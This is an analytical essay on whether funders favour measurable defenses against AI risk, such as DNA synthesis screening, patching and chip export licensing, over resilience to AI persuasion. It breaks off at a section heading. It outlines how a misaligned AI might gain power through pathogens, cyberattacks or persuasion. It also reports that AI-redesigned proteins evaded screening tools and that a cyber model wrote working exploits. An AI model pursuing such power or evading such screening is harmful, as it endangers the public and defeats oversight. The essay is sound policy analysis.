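# Does Measurability Steer Defensive Spending? Countable Chokepoints and Unmeasured Resilience to AI Persuasion

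## What is the streetlight effect, and how could it apply to defenses against AI?

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easiest to see rather than where the thing is most likely to be. It can also affect spending. A funder may pay for the work whose results are easiest to see, even though other work would probably do more good.

The streetlight effect could plausibly occur in defenses against dangerous AI, because some of them produce results that anyone can count. A DNA synthesis company can count the orders it has screened for dangerous sequences, a software maker can count the flaws it has fixed, and a government can count the export licenses it has granted for advanced chips. But there is no agreed way to measure how well a population would keep its judgment during a mass persuasion campaign run by an AI or by people using one. If AI developers, funders and governments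 favor work they can measure, money may go to screening, patching and licensing for reasons that have little to do with where the danger lies.

### The drunk and the lamppost

The streetlight effect is named after a joke. A policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a lamppost and helps him search. When the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there, the drunk says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The joke dates back to at least 1924. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a note to a mailing list on American English, traced it to a Boston Herald column of May 24 that year, in which a man who lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square because the light is better there.

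In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on the methodology of behavioral science, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan named "the principle of the drunkard's search" after the joke. He complained that it spoiled much of the effort in behavioral science and in the philosophy of that science. The name "streetlight effect" came later; the journalist David Freedman used it as the title of a 2010 article in *Discover*.

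In the streetlight joke, the drunk knows where he lost his keys, so the listener knows he is searching in the wrong place. But a foundation or ministry that funds defenses against AI does not know which defenses would reduce risk the most, and neither do its critics.

### Chokepoints and resilience

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned system, or a person with a capable and obedient one, might gain power by physical means, such as releasing an engineered pathogen or attacking the computers that run hospitals and power grids. It might also gain power by persuading the public, winning over officials or recruiting helpers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI risks, covers these dangers in separate chapters. It classes influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological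 and chemical risks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. The report finds cause for concern about both physical attacks and persuasion. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and experiments show that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content.

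The two routes sometimes overlap. Many computer break-ins begin with a deceptive message to an employee, and a laboratory worker recruited by an AI might obtain a pathogen that no supplier would sell to a stranger. Still, the defenses against them differ considerably.

A chokepoint defense is a control at a narrow step that many attacks must pass through. Someone who wants to build a virus from a published sequence has to obtain the DNA, and may have to buy it. An intruder needs a software flaw to exploit, and anyone who wants to train a very large model needs advanced chips. Such a control works against many different plans at once, including plans the defender has not thought of. Events at a chokepoint are also easy to count, because they happen at a known place where someone can log them.

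Societal resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock, keep functioning and recover. The definition in *Resilience*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), also includes the ability to resist a hazard and to adapt or transform afterwards. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess countries for AI risks by their vulnerability (background conditions that make a society easier to hurt), coping capacity (the means to respond and recover right after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that change the odds over the medium and long term). *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) emphasizes adaptation, and defines a resilient society as one that can repeat a cycle of identifying the risks AI creates, working out responses, carrying them out and measuring how well they work. On this definition,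 measurement is part of resilience, so a society that cannot tell whether its responses to persuasion work cannot complete the cycle for persuasion.

Epistemic resilience is the part of societal resilience that concerns belief, namely the ability of a population and its institutions to keep forming sound judgments while someone tries to mislead them. The measurement gap is the difference between how well people can measure the results of chokepoint defenses and those of epistemic resilience. Officials can count some other aspects of resilience. Gandhi and colleagues suggest indicators that include stockpiles of medical countermeasures, the training of emergency responders and the rate at which organizations adopt software patches. Even so, they warn that assessing any sort of resilience is hard, because many variables affect it and data on past shocks are often sparse. When they tried their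 framework on Australia with public data, they often had trouble getting up-to-date figures, and they found no cybersecurity index that broke its scores down in a useful way. Their main difficulty was judging whether Australia's performance was adequate without a defined ideal or comparable scores from other countries.

### From alarms fitted to fires survived

An output is something a program does and can count, such as orders screened or people trained. An outcome is the change in risk or harm that the program's designers want the output to cause. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for people who monitor and evaluate programs, describes a longer chain, in which activities lead to outputs, outputs start to cause outcomes, and outcomes contribute in time to an impact. For defenses against AI, it is enough to separate what a program did from what changed because of it.

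The number of smoke alarms given out can be a poor guide to the protection they provide. Between July 1997 and January 1998, a program in inner London gave 20,050 free alarms to 19,950 households and offered free installation. DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues (2002) tested the effect in a randomized trial, *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms*. They paired 40 poor electoral wards by level of deprivation and randomly assigned one ward in each pair to the giveaway. Over the next two years, the rate of fire injuries in the giveaway wards was 1.3 times the rate in the other wards, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9, which is compatible with no effect and leaves room for only a modest benefit. The reason was that the giveaway wards had no more working alarms than the others. When a researcher visited a sample of council homes 12 to 18 months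 after the giveaway, 16% of those in the giveaway wards had an installed, working alarm, compared with 17% in the other wards.

Oklahoma City had earlier run a program of nearly the same design, and hospital admissions and deaths from house fires fell by 80% in the area that received alarms. The two programs had reached the same share of their target households, so anyone who saw only the number of alarms given out would have rated London and Oklahoma City as equally successful. DiGuiseppi and colleagues think that part of the fall in Oklahoma City may have been regression to the mean (an area chosen for its bad record tends to improve anyway), and that its residents may have been more likely to install and maintain the alarms.

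A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they cannot measure directly. The share of homes with a working alarm is a proxy for protection from fire, and a much closer one than the number of alarms shipped. Other proxies are only loosely related to what they represent. For example, the framework of Gandhi and colleagues includes the number of a country's users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a proxy for its supply of cybersecurity professionals.

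The London researchers could check their proxy against the outcome because house fires are common and hospitals and fire brigades keep records of them. Prevented harms are harder to measure. Lord, Feldman and colleagues (2026) report in *Burn Prevention in the Home* that an American Red Cross campaign has installed 3,155,254 smoke alarms and saved 2,479 lives. Volunteers can count the alarms they install, but counting lives saved requires judging what would have happened without the alarms. Defenses against an AI catastrophe are harder still to evaluate, because the catastrophe is rare or has never occurred. This applies to DNA screening as much as to epistemic resilience, since a log of screened orders measures output but doesn't show whether screening prevented a catastrophe. Chokepoint defenses still have the advantage of good outputs to count and at least a short argument from those outputs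 to safety.

### What would count as measurability bias

Measurability bias means giving more money to the easier-to-measure of two options when both have the same expected reduction in risk per dollar. That expectation must rest on the best available evidence rather than the funder's beliefs, because otherwise a funder who underrated everything he couldn't measure would count as unbiased. The returns must also be the same over the whole range of spending in question, because returns usually fall as spending rises, and a sensible funder stops sooner where they fall faster. One lopsided choice may be an accident, so identifying bias requires a pattern over many choices.

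Suppose, with invented figures, that a foundation has $10 million to divide between DNA screening and epistemic resilience, and that on the best evidence each million would lower the chance of catastrophe by the same amount in either area. If the foundation gives $8 million to screening because it can report the number of orders screened, it shows measurability bias. But if a million dollars of screening lowers the chance of catastrophe by twice as much as a million dollars of resilience work, the same division shows no such bias, and if anything gives screening too little. The accounts would look identical in both cases, so the division alone can't show whether the foundation is biased. An even division could also reflect bias, since the appeal of countable results might be all that keeps a foundation from giving most of its money to resilience.

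Unequal spending alone, then, does not show bias. Chokepoint defenses might deserve more because a pandemic would kill more people than a propaganda campaign, or because screening is cheap and involves few companies. Governments may also avoid working on epistemic resilience because citizens object to officials taking an interest in their beliefs, an objection that hardly arises over DNA orders. The framework of Gandhi and colleagues illustrates, on a small scale, how hard it is to infer a motive from a pattern. Gandhi and colleagues developed indicators for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, but none for persuasion. They give reasons other than measurability for this choice: the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report highlights those risks, and AI developers already set capability thresholds for them. They add that later versions should cover more risks. Measurability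 might still have influenced the developers who chose the thresholds, but the framework itself is not evidence that it did.

There is also a reasonable case for working where the light is. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a blog post about physics, concedes that scientists sometimes fool themselves into solving an easy problem in place of a hard one. But it argues that scientists, unlike the drunk, build technology. Their search spaces are too large to explore blindly, so they need better instruments, and the lit area can be a good place to develop them. Applied to spending on defense, this means that the expected benefit of a measurable program should include what people learn from it. For example, a funder might reasonably pay for DNA screening partly because the results will improve the next program. This learning only strengthens the case for measurable programs if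 it also helps with problems that are harder to measure, and years of excellent data on DNA orders may not help anyone understand how people respond to a persuasive machine.

Measurability bias is therefore hard to prove directly. Proof would require comparing the benefits of two kinds of defense when the benefit of one is unknown. The available evidence is indirect, such as the reasons decision-makers give for their choices, or how their spending changes when a new measure becomes available.

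### Goodhart's law and the McNamara fallacy

Two other criticisms of measurement are often confused with the streetlight effect. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes how Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

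The harm done by targeting a measure depends on how the measure differs from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the simplest case, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, so that very large ones are extremely rare, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law holds. If large discrepancies are common enough, as when ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than G has, the highest scores come mostly from error. Among those scores, a higher M goes with a lower G, so choosing the option with the highest score gives a worse result than choosing one with a lower score.

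*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in listing four ways a measure can fail to track a goal. In the regressional form, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal form, hard optimization reaches a range where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal form, the measure and the goal move together but neither causes the other, so changing the measure does not advance the goal. In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure for their own ends.

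Goodhart's law would apply to DNA screening if, for example, a government paid suppliers for each order they screened and some suppliers split harmless orders in two to be paid twice. The streetlight effect would arise earlier, in the decision to spend on screening rather than on something else, and it could cause harm even if every supplier counted its orders honestly. The London smoke alarms illustrate neither problem. Nobody inflated the number, but it had little to do with whether people were safe.

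The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of treating what is hard to measure as unimportant. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich named it in 1971 after Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense for much of the 1960s, and described it in four steps. People first measure what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Then they disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, then presume it is not very important, and finally deny that it exists. In early 1962, General Edward Lansdale reportedly told McNamara that his list of metrics for Vietnam lacked an "x-factor". McNamara is said to have pencilled it in and asked what it was, then erased it when Lansdale said it was the feelings of the ordinary rural Vietnamese.

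A funder can show the streetlight effect without committing this fallacy. Imagine a grant officer who thinks persuasion is the more serious danger but still recommends DNA screening, because her board expects a result within the year and she would have no progress on resilience to report. She chooses the measurable work without believing that it matters more. A colleague who has followed Yankelovich's steps would recommend the same grant because he believes resilience work has little benefit, and he would sincerely deny any bias. A credible measure of epistemic resilience would probably change her recommendation at once, but it might not change his unless someone first persuaded him that there was something to measure.

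## What do chokepoint defenses count, and how well do the counts track safety?

The grant officer who recommends DNA screening so that she can show results would probably tell her board, a year later, how many more orders suppliers had screened. Whether a million more screened orders made anyone safer depends on how often the screening would have recognized something dangerous and how easily a dangerous buyer could use a supplier that doesn't screen.

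For both software flaws and advanced chips, the usual counts leave out whatever bypasses the controls at these chokepoints. Some of the available figures are much better than others, though, and a few come fairly close to measuring safety.

### Who screens DNA orders, and how

A laboratory orders synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence it wants. The supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, outlines this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Many suppliers follow the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which five firms founded in November 2009. Under this protocol, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic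 acid screening policies*, a human expert reviews every match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. Members keep records for eight years.

A supplier can therefore count the orders it screened, flagged and refused. The number of flagged orders is hard to interpret, because screening software raises false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, a standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to a sequence of concern. A supplier may flag more orders than last year because it had more suspicious customers, or only because it changed its software.

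The usual estimate of the system's reach is that the consortium's members handle about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress think tank, also sets a goal of 80% for 2030, but it counts the companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. The two percentages can differ widely. There are roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA. As a hypothetical example, if the 20 largest made 80% of all the DNA and only those 20 screened orders, coverage would be 80% by volume but 10% by company. Coverage by volume measures the share of ordinary orders that get checked, but an attacker can choose among companies, and a small one may serve him as well as a large one.

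Staff at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds DNA screening, wrote the IFP paper and modeled the effect of coverage with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In their model, a buyer may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get caught, or try again after a refusal. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers makes hardly any difference, because the buyer can still avoid the few that screen. The benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. If this is roughly right, a program could double the number of suppliers that screen and add almost no safety. Nobody can check the model's probabilities against the behavior of real attackers, since there is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA.

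The same paper compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. Low coverage may work against car thieves, despite the finding that it is nearly useless for screening, because they steal repeatedly. If 2% of cars carry the device, someone who steals 50 cars has about a 64% chance of taking at least one that does. Someone who wants the DNA for a single virus needs far fewer purchases, so low coverage is much less likely to catch them.

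### The rules in late 2026

The US issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research center, found that compliance was widespread. A 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it let suppliers attest to their own screening. According to IFP, later tests showed that some suppliers that claimed to screen did not screen well enough.

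On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the framework with a policy that relies on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify its customers, and report flagged orders. NIST will test both the software and the suppliers. The government is phasing in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

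The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall objected that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, not those already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the magazine *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening.

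Neither the EU nor the UK had a screening mandate in force when IFP surveyed the field in June 2026, though the EU had included screening in its Biotech Act and the UK had named mandatory screening a priority. About 25% of gene-length suppliers are in the United States and 11% in the EU, so perfect compliance in both would cover only 36% of suppliers, well short of the range where benefits are large in the model. China has 33%, more than either. A national rule can still affect suppliers abroad. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

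### What happened when researchers sent test orders

Researchers have tried to find out what suppliers do with a dangerous order by placing some themselves.

The best-known attempt was by a team under Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt (2024) described it to a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped DNA, and the team received enough to make the virus three times over, though the person placing the orders had no ties to influenza research.

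The team's leader did give Congress the figure of 36 out of 38, but it is the team's account of its own work. It also does not show that 36 suppliers failed to screen. Everything the suppliers did was legal, and a supplier could have shipped because it never screened the order, because its software missed the match, or because an employee saw the match and judged the order acceptable. The test measured what a buyer could obtain, which is much closer to safety than a count of screened orders, though it does not identify what each supplier should fix.

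Other tests support the same conclusion, but outsiders can't easily check them. IFP cites a 2025 study that found many suppliers shipping potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, but concedes that the study's methods were hotly debated. The IFP authors also took part in one unpublished study and reviewed evidence from two others, which they say confirmed the general conclusion. The researchers withheld the results to avoid exposing specific weaknesses. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) project *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* aims, among other things, to find where suppliers' screening differs and which sequences of concern go unflagged. Funders can find many public counts of activity, but some of the best evidence on effectiveness stays private for good reason.

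Test orders also need careful interpretation. In its own exercise, NIST placed 12 orders, and suppliers processed three without follow-up and asked questions about the other nine. A supplier that asked nothing might not have screened the order, might have screened it and judged the sequence safe, or might have noticed the problem and recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. In the last case the system worked as it should, but an evaluator who reported only the share of orders processed without questions would count it as a failure.

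Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, but AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different while its function may survive. A 2025 study in *Science*, led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether screening tools would recognize such variants. *Red-teaming as an imperative* reports that AI-generated variants of certain proteins escaped at least one screening system in every case. After a patch, the software flagged 97% of the redesigned variants. IFP adds that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function when researchers made them, so some of the variants that escaped might not have worked either.

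The same group then tested four patched tools on shorter fragments, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of them robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. These gains address a known weakness. But the 97% is a share of sequences that researchers designed for a test. Nobody knows what share of the hazardous orders suppliers receive would be flagged, and a flag only helps if an employee acts on it.

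The score can also become outdated. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), by staff at Sentinel Bio, says that new methods of assembling DNA have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself, and that many current protocols may be inadequate against AI agents without further patches. Its targets for 2030 include both coverage and effectiveness, with the latter requiring 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

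### What 80% coverage and 97% detection would buy

Suppose suppliers who screen make up 80% of the market and catch 97% of the hazardous orders they receive. Screening then stops a buyer who picks a supplier at random 77.6% of the time (0.80 × 0.97), but it hardly ever stops a buyer who seeks out a supplier that doesn't screen. The number of orders screened is the same in both cases, except for the hazardous order itself.

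Real attackers would presumably include both kinds. Let *k* be the share who can find a supplier that doesn't screen. The overall rate at which screening stops them is

(1 − *k*) × 0.80 × 0.97.

If *k* is 50%, the rate is 38.8%. Raising detection from 97% to 99% would lift the rate to only 39.6%, while lowering *k* to 40% would lift it to 46.6%. Developers of screening software can measure detection to within a percentage point or so, but nobody has measured *k*, which matters more in this example.

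The 77.6% figure also applies only to a buyer who tries once. If he could keep choosing suppliers at random and refusals had no other consequence, he would succeed within three attempts 53% of the time. A refusal therefore protects much more if the supplier reports it and someone investigates, but a count of refusals doesn't show whether that happened.

Because *k* matters so much, IFP wants to keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen, and warns against publishing a list of those that do. The new US policy may make this harder, since federally funded researchers will have to know which suppliers have a certificate. Some uncertainty would remain, because a supplier without one might still screen. Still, a government that published the names to show progress would help attackers work out which suppliers to avoid.

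Analysts have also tried to estimate the outcome directly. IFP cites a cost-benefit estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that the UK would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, mostly by avoiding pandemic losses. Such an estimate requires assumptions about how likely an engineered pandemic is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood. Better records of screened orders would do little to settle either assumption.

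### From a software flaw to an installed fix

An attacker needs to know of a software flaw before using it, and a fix protects a computer only after someone installs it. Before that, someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, disclose it to the software's maintainers, and write and release a patch. Some flaws are dropped or delayed at each step, so the number of flaws found can be much larger than the number of fixes in use.

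OpenAI gave figures for the upper part of this funnel on November 5, 2026, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The largest were for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. ITPro reported that the model flagged 2,308 potential flaws, reproduced 1,726, and helped write working exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system, for 948 of them (*OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*). CNA reported that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown and that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers, with proposed patches.

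| Stage | Linux kernel | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as potential flaws | 2,308 | Not reported |
| Reproduced | 1,726 | 81 previously unknown, high severity |
| Working exploit | 948, of which 588 previously unknown | Not reported |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 304 critical findings | 81 |
| Patched | Not reported | Many |
| Fix installed by users | Not reported | Not reported |

The reports do not state whether all 304 disclosed findings are among the 948 with exploits, so dividing 304 by 948 would not give a reliable disclosure rate. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* gives 1,724 reproduced flaws instead of 1,726 and says that OpenAI is working on fixes for the rest.

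Even for Firefox, where the work has gone furthest, accounts of the patches differ, and none gives the number of fixes installed. CNA reported that Mozilla, which makes the browser, had begun releasing fixes, while ITPro reported that Mozilla had patched the flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported fixes for "many" of them and quoted a Mozilla engineer who said the model had helped ship fixes to millions of users. Firefox can update itself, so most users probably get a fix soon after its release. A fix to the Linux kernel usually has to go through the makers of a particular version of Linux and then be installed by an administrator, who may put off restarting a busy server. The smoke alarms in London failed at this stage, because residents had received them but not put them to use.

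*Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's announcement of a program to help volunteers who maintain free software, says that "discovery alone does not protect users." The program's security engineers check findings before passing them on to maintainers, and help write the patches. Many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so an organization that sent them twice as many unchecked reports might double its count of disclosed flaws while slowing repairs.

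### How many flaws are left?

The number of flaws found is a share of an unknown total, and it depends heavily on which model is used to search. Clubic reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 exploits for the kernel, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 with the same research tool. The kernel presumably hadn't become almost six times as dangerous between the two tests. Mozilla's engineers had already run several generations of leading models over Firefox's code before GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws in it and showed that 30 known problems were worse than expected. Firefox was therefore not nearly free of flaws after the earlier searches.

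Occasionally, a search's findings can be compared with a later list of flaws. In dnsmasq, a widely used networking program, OpenAI's coding agent flagged patterns matching four of six flaws that were later added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Six flaws is a small sample, but the comparison gives a detection rate, which a count of thousands of findings does not.

SiliconANGLE also describes a case that may be the best evidence that a particular fix hurt attackers. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers break into software in front of judges, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that a researcher had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Contestants then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries. Those entries probably depended on the flaw, so a single patch seems to have disabled most of the attacks that skilled people had prepared. The contestants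 may have had other reasons, and six entries are a small sample. Still, the withdrawals are better evidence of safety than the 948 exploits, because they show how a fix affected people who were trying to break in.

Across the whole industry, the figures are less encouraging. ITPro cites Google's threat intelligence group, which found in October 2026 that the number of flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the number attackers were exploiting had risen similarly. Disclosures can therefore double without any visible fall in attacks. Finding flaws may still be useful, because better AI models could have helped both attackers and defenders, and the number exploited might have risen more without the defenders' work.

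Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, made a more useful comparison in November. He wrote that fixes were "coming in faster than the new reports", and added that this sounded lovely if true. If fixes outpace reports for long enough, the backlog of known flaws shrinks. A count of discoveries can't show this, because it rises whether or not the flaws are fixed. Attackers can also use exploits that leak or that they otherwise obtain, and OpenAI classes GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" on its own scale of cybersecurity risk. Finding a flaw reduces risk only if the fix reaches users before an attacker finds or obtains the same flaw.

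### Licensed chips and smuggled chips

The US Commerce Department requires licenses for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Some argue that chips suit regulation because anyone can count them. Officials can count license applications, approvals and refusals, and manufacturers know what they ship, so the figures for legal sales are fairly exact. But these figures omit smuggled chips, so they don't measure the outcome that matters, which is how much computing power reaches the people the controls are meant to keep from having it.

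*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates the number of smuggled chips, which official export counts miss. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The upper end is at least 20 times the lower end. An error of that size is enough to change what the official count implies about the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that licensed exports to a country halve from 400,000 chips a year to 200,000. If smuggling rose from 50,000 to 150,000 over the same period, the total number of chips arriving would fall by only 22%. If smuggling rose by 200,000, the total would not fall at all.

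Officials can also count prosecutions and seizures. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or about 4% of the median CNAS estimate for 2024. A rise in such cases could mean better enforcement or more smuggling.

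Policy can also change what a license means. The same month, President Trump said that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Each license granted under such a policy adds both to the sales that the government can track and to the computing power in China, though part of that increase may only replace smuggled chips. Either way, a larger number of licenses would be poor evidence that the controls were keeping chips out. Neither the licenses nor the smuggling estimates include computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data center abroad.

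Chip figures track safety better than DNA figures in one respect. Training a very large model can take tens of thousands of chips, so smuggling in 1% of them leaves a developer far short. Partial control of chips therefore brings partial benefits, and even a rough estimate of the number smuggled helps show how well the controls are working. With DNA, a single successful purchase may give an attacker what he needs, so an estimate that 99% of hazardous orders fail would still leave open whether the other 1% was enough.

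### Which counts are evidence of reduced risk?

One way to judge a count is to ask whether it would change if the defense were failing. The number of DNA orders screened would stay the same if a dangerous buyer went elsewhere. The number of licensed chips would not change either. The number of flaws found might even rise if software makers were releasing worse code.

| Count | Share of what | Evidence of |
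|---|---|---|
| DNA orders screened | All DNA orders, including those to suppliers that don't screen | Activity |
| Suppliers that screen | All suppliers | Some reduction in risk at high coverage, if attackers can't tell who screens |
| Test orders stopped | Test orders sent, including to suppliers that don't screen | Reduced risk, for the kinds of order tested |
| Redesigned sequences flagged | Sequences in the test | Better software, for the designs tested |
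| Flaws found or exploits written | An unknown total | Activity, and the skill of the searcher |
| Computers with the fix installed | Computers that need it | Reduced risk from that flaw |
| Chips licensed | Sales for which someone sought permission | Activity |
| Smuggled chips, estimated | All restricted chips that arrive | Reduced risk if the estimate falls by more than its margin of error |

The better measures in the table come from someone either playing the attacker or examining what attackers managed to do. Esvelt's team reported on only 38 suppliers, and the contest in Berlin had six Firefox entries, yet both are more informative than counts that run into the thousands. Such tests are possible at chokepoints because the tester knows where the attack has to pass and can tell whether it succeeded by checking whether the DNA arrived or the browser was compromised.

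This limits what the grant officer could claim for her million screened orders. To show her board that the money had made anyone safer, she would also have to pay for test orders, including orders to suppliers the program had not reached. The result might be embarrassing, and she might have to keep part of it secret. If she and her board prefer the count of screened orders, they are choosing the easier figure even within DNA screening, before anyone has compared screening with resilience to persuasion.

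## Why is there no agreed measure of a society's resilience to persuasion?

Researchers can simulate attacks with persuasion too, by letting an AI try to change people's minds and recording how far it succeeds. Several large experiments have now produced fairly precise figures for how persuasive AI models are. Estimating from these figures how well a society would withstand a persuasion campaign is much harder. More money would remove some of the difficulties but do little about others.

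### How persuasive AI models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how AI compares with skilled humans at persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the effect is the difference from that group in percentage points.

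The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than every human group, moving attitudes by 13 to 14 points, depending on which experiments the researchers pooled.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
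| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from how much it says. An AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12, and its lead disappeared. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

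When the team surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group that later appeared in *Science*, examined what makes one AI more persuasive than another. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and a better prompt by as much as 27%. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

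Each of these figures depends on both the persuader and the public. The researchers compared persuaders while keeping the public roughly the same. Someone could instead test the same AI on people in two countries and call the country with the smaller shift more resilient, but other researchers would have good reasons to reject that conclusion.

### A failed manipulation leaves no record

*Conceptual and methodological approaches in societal resilience research* (Juraitė, Iarovyi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 articles on disinformation. It defines resilience as a state in which disinformation does not reach a significant share of citizens, or at least does not persuade those it reaches to spread it. Resilience in this sense consists of things that did not happen. Nobody records it when someone reads an AI-written rumor, finds it silly and scrolls on, whereas a DNA supplier that refuses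 an order has the customer's name and the sequence on file.

Suppose investigators uncover three successful campaigns in each of two countries. If the first country faced four campaigns and the second faced 300, the first resisted 25% of them and the second 99%. The investigators can't tell these countries apart unless they also know how many campaigns failed.

Successful manipulation can also go unrecorded, because its victims may not notice it. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Asking citizens in a survey whether they had recently been manipulated would therefore probably be of little use.

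Social media platforms and AI companies keep logs that could reveal many of the failed attempts, so part of this obstacle is a lack of data. But logs would not show what people would have believed if the campaign hadn't happened. Experiments use a control group to estimate this, but a country facing a nationwide campaign doesn't have one.

### Attackers change their methods

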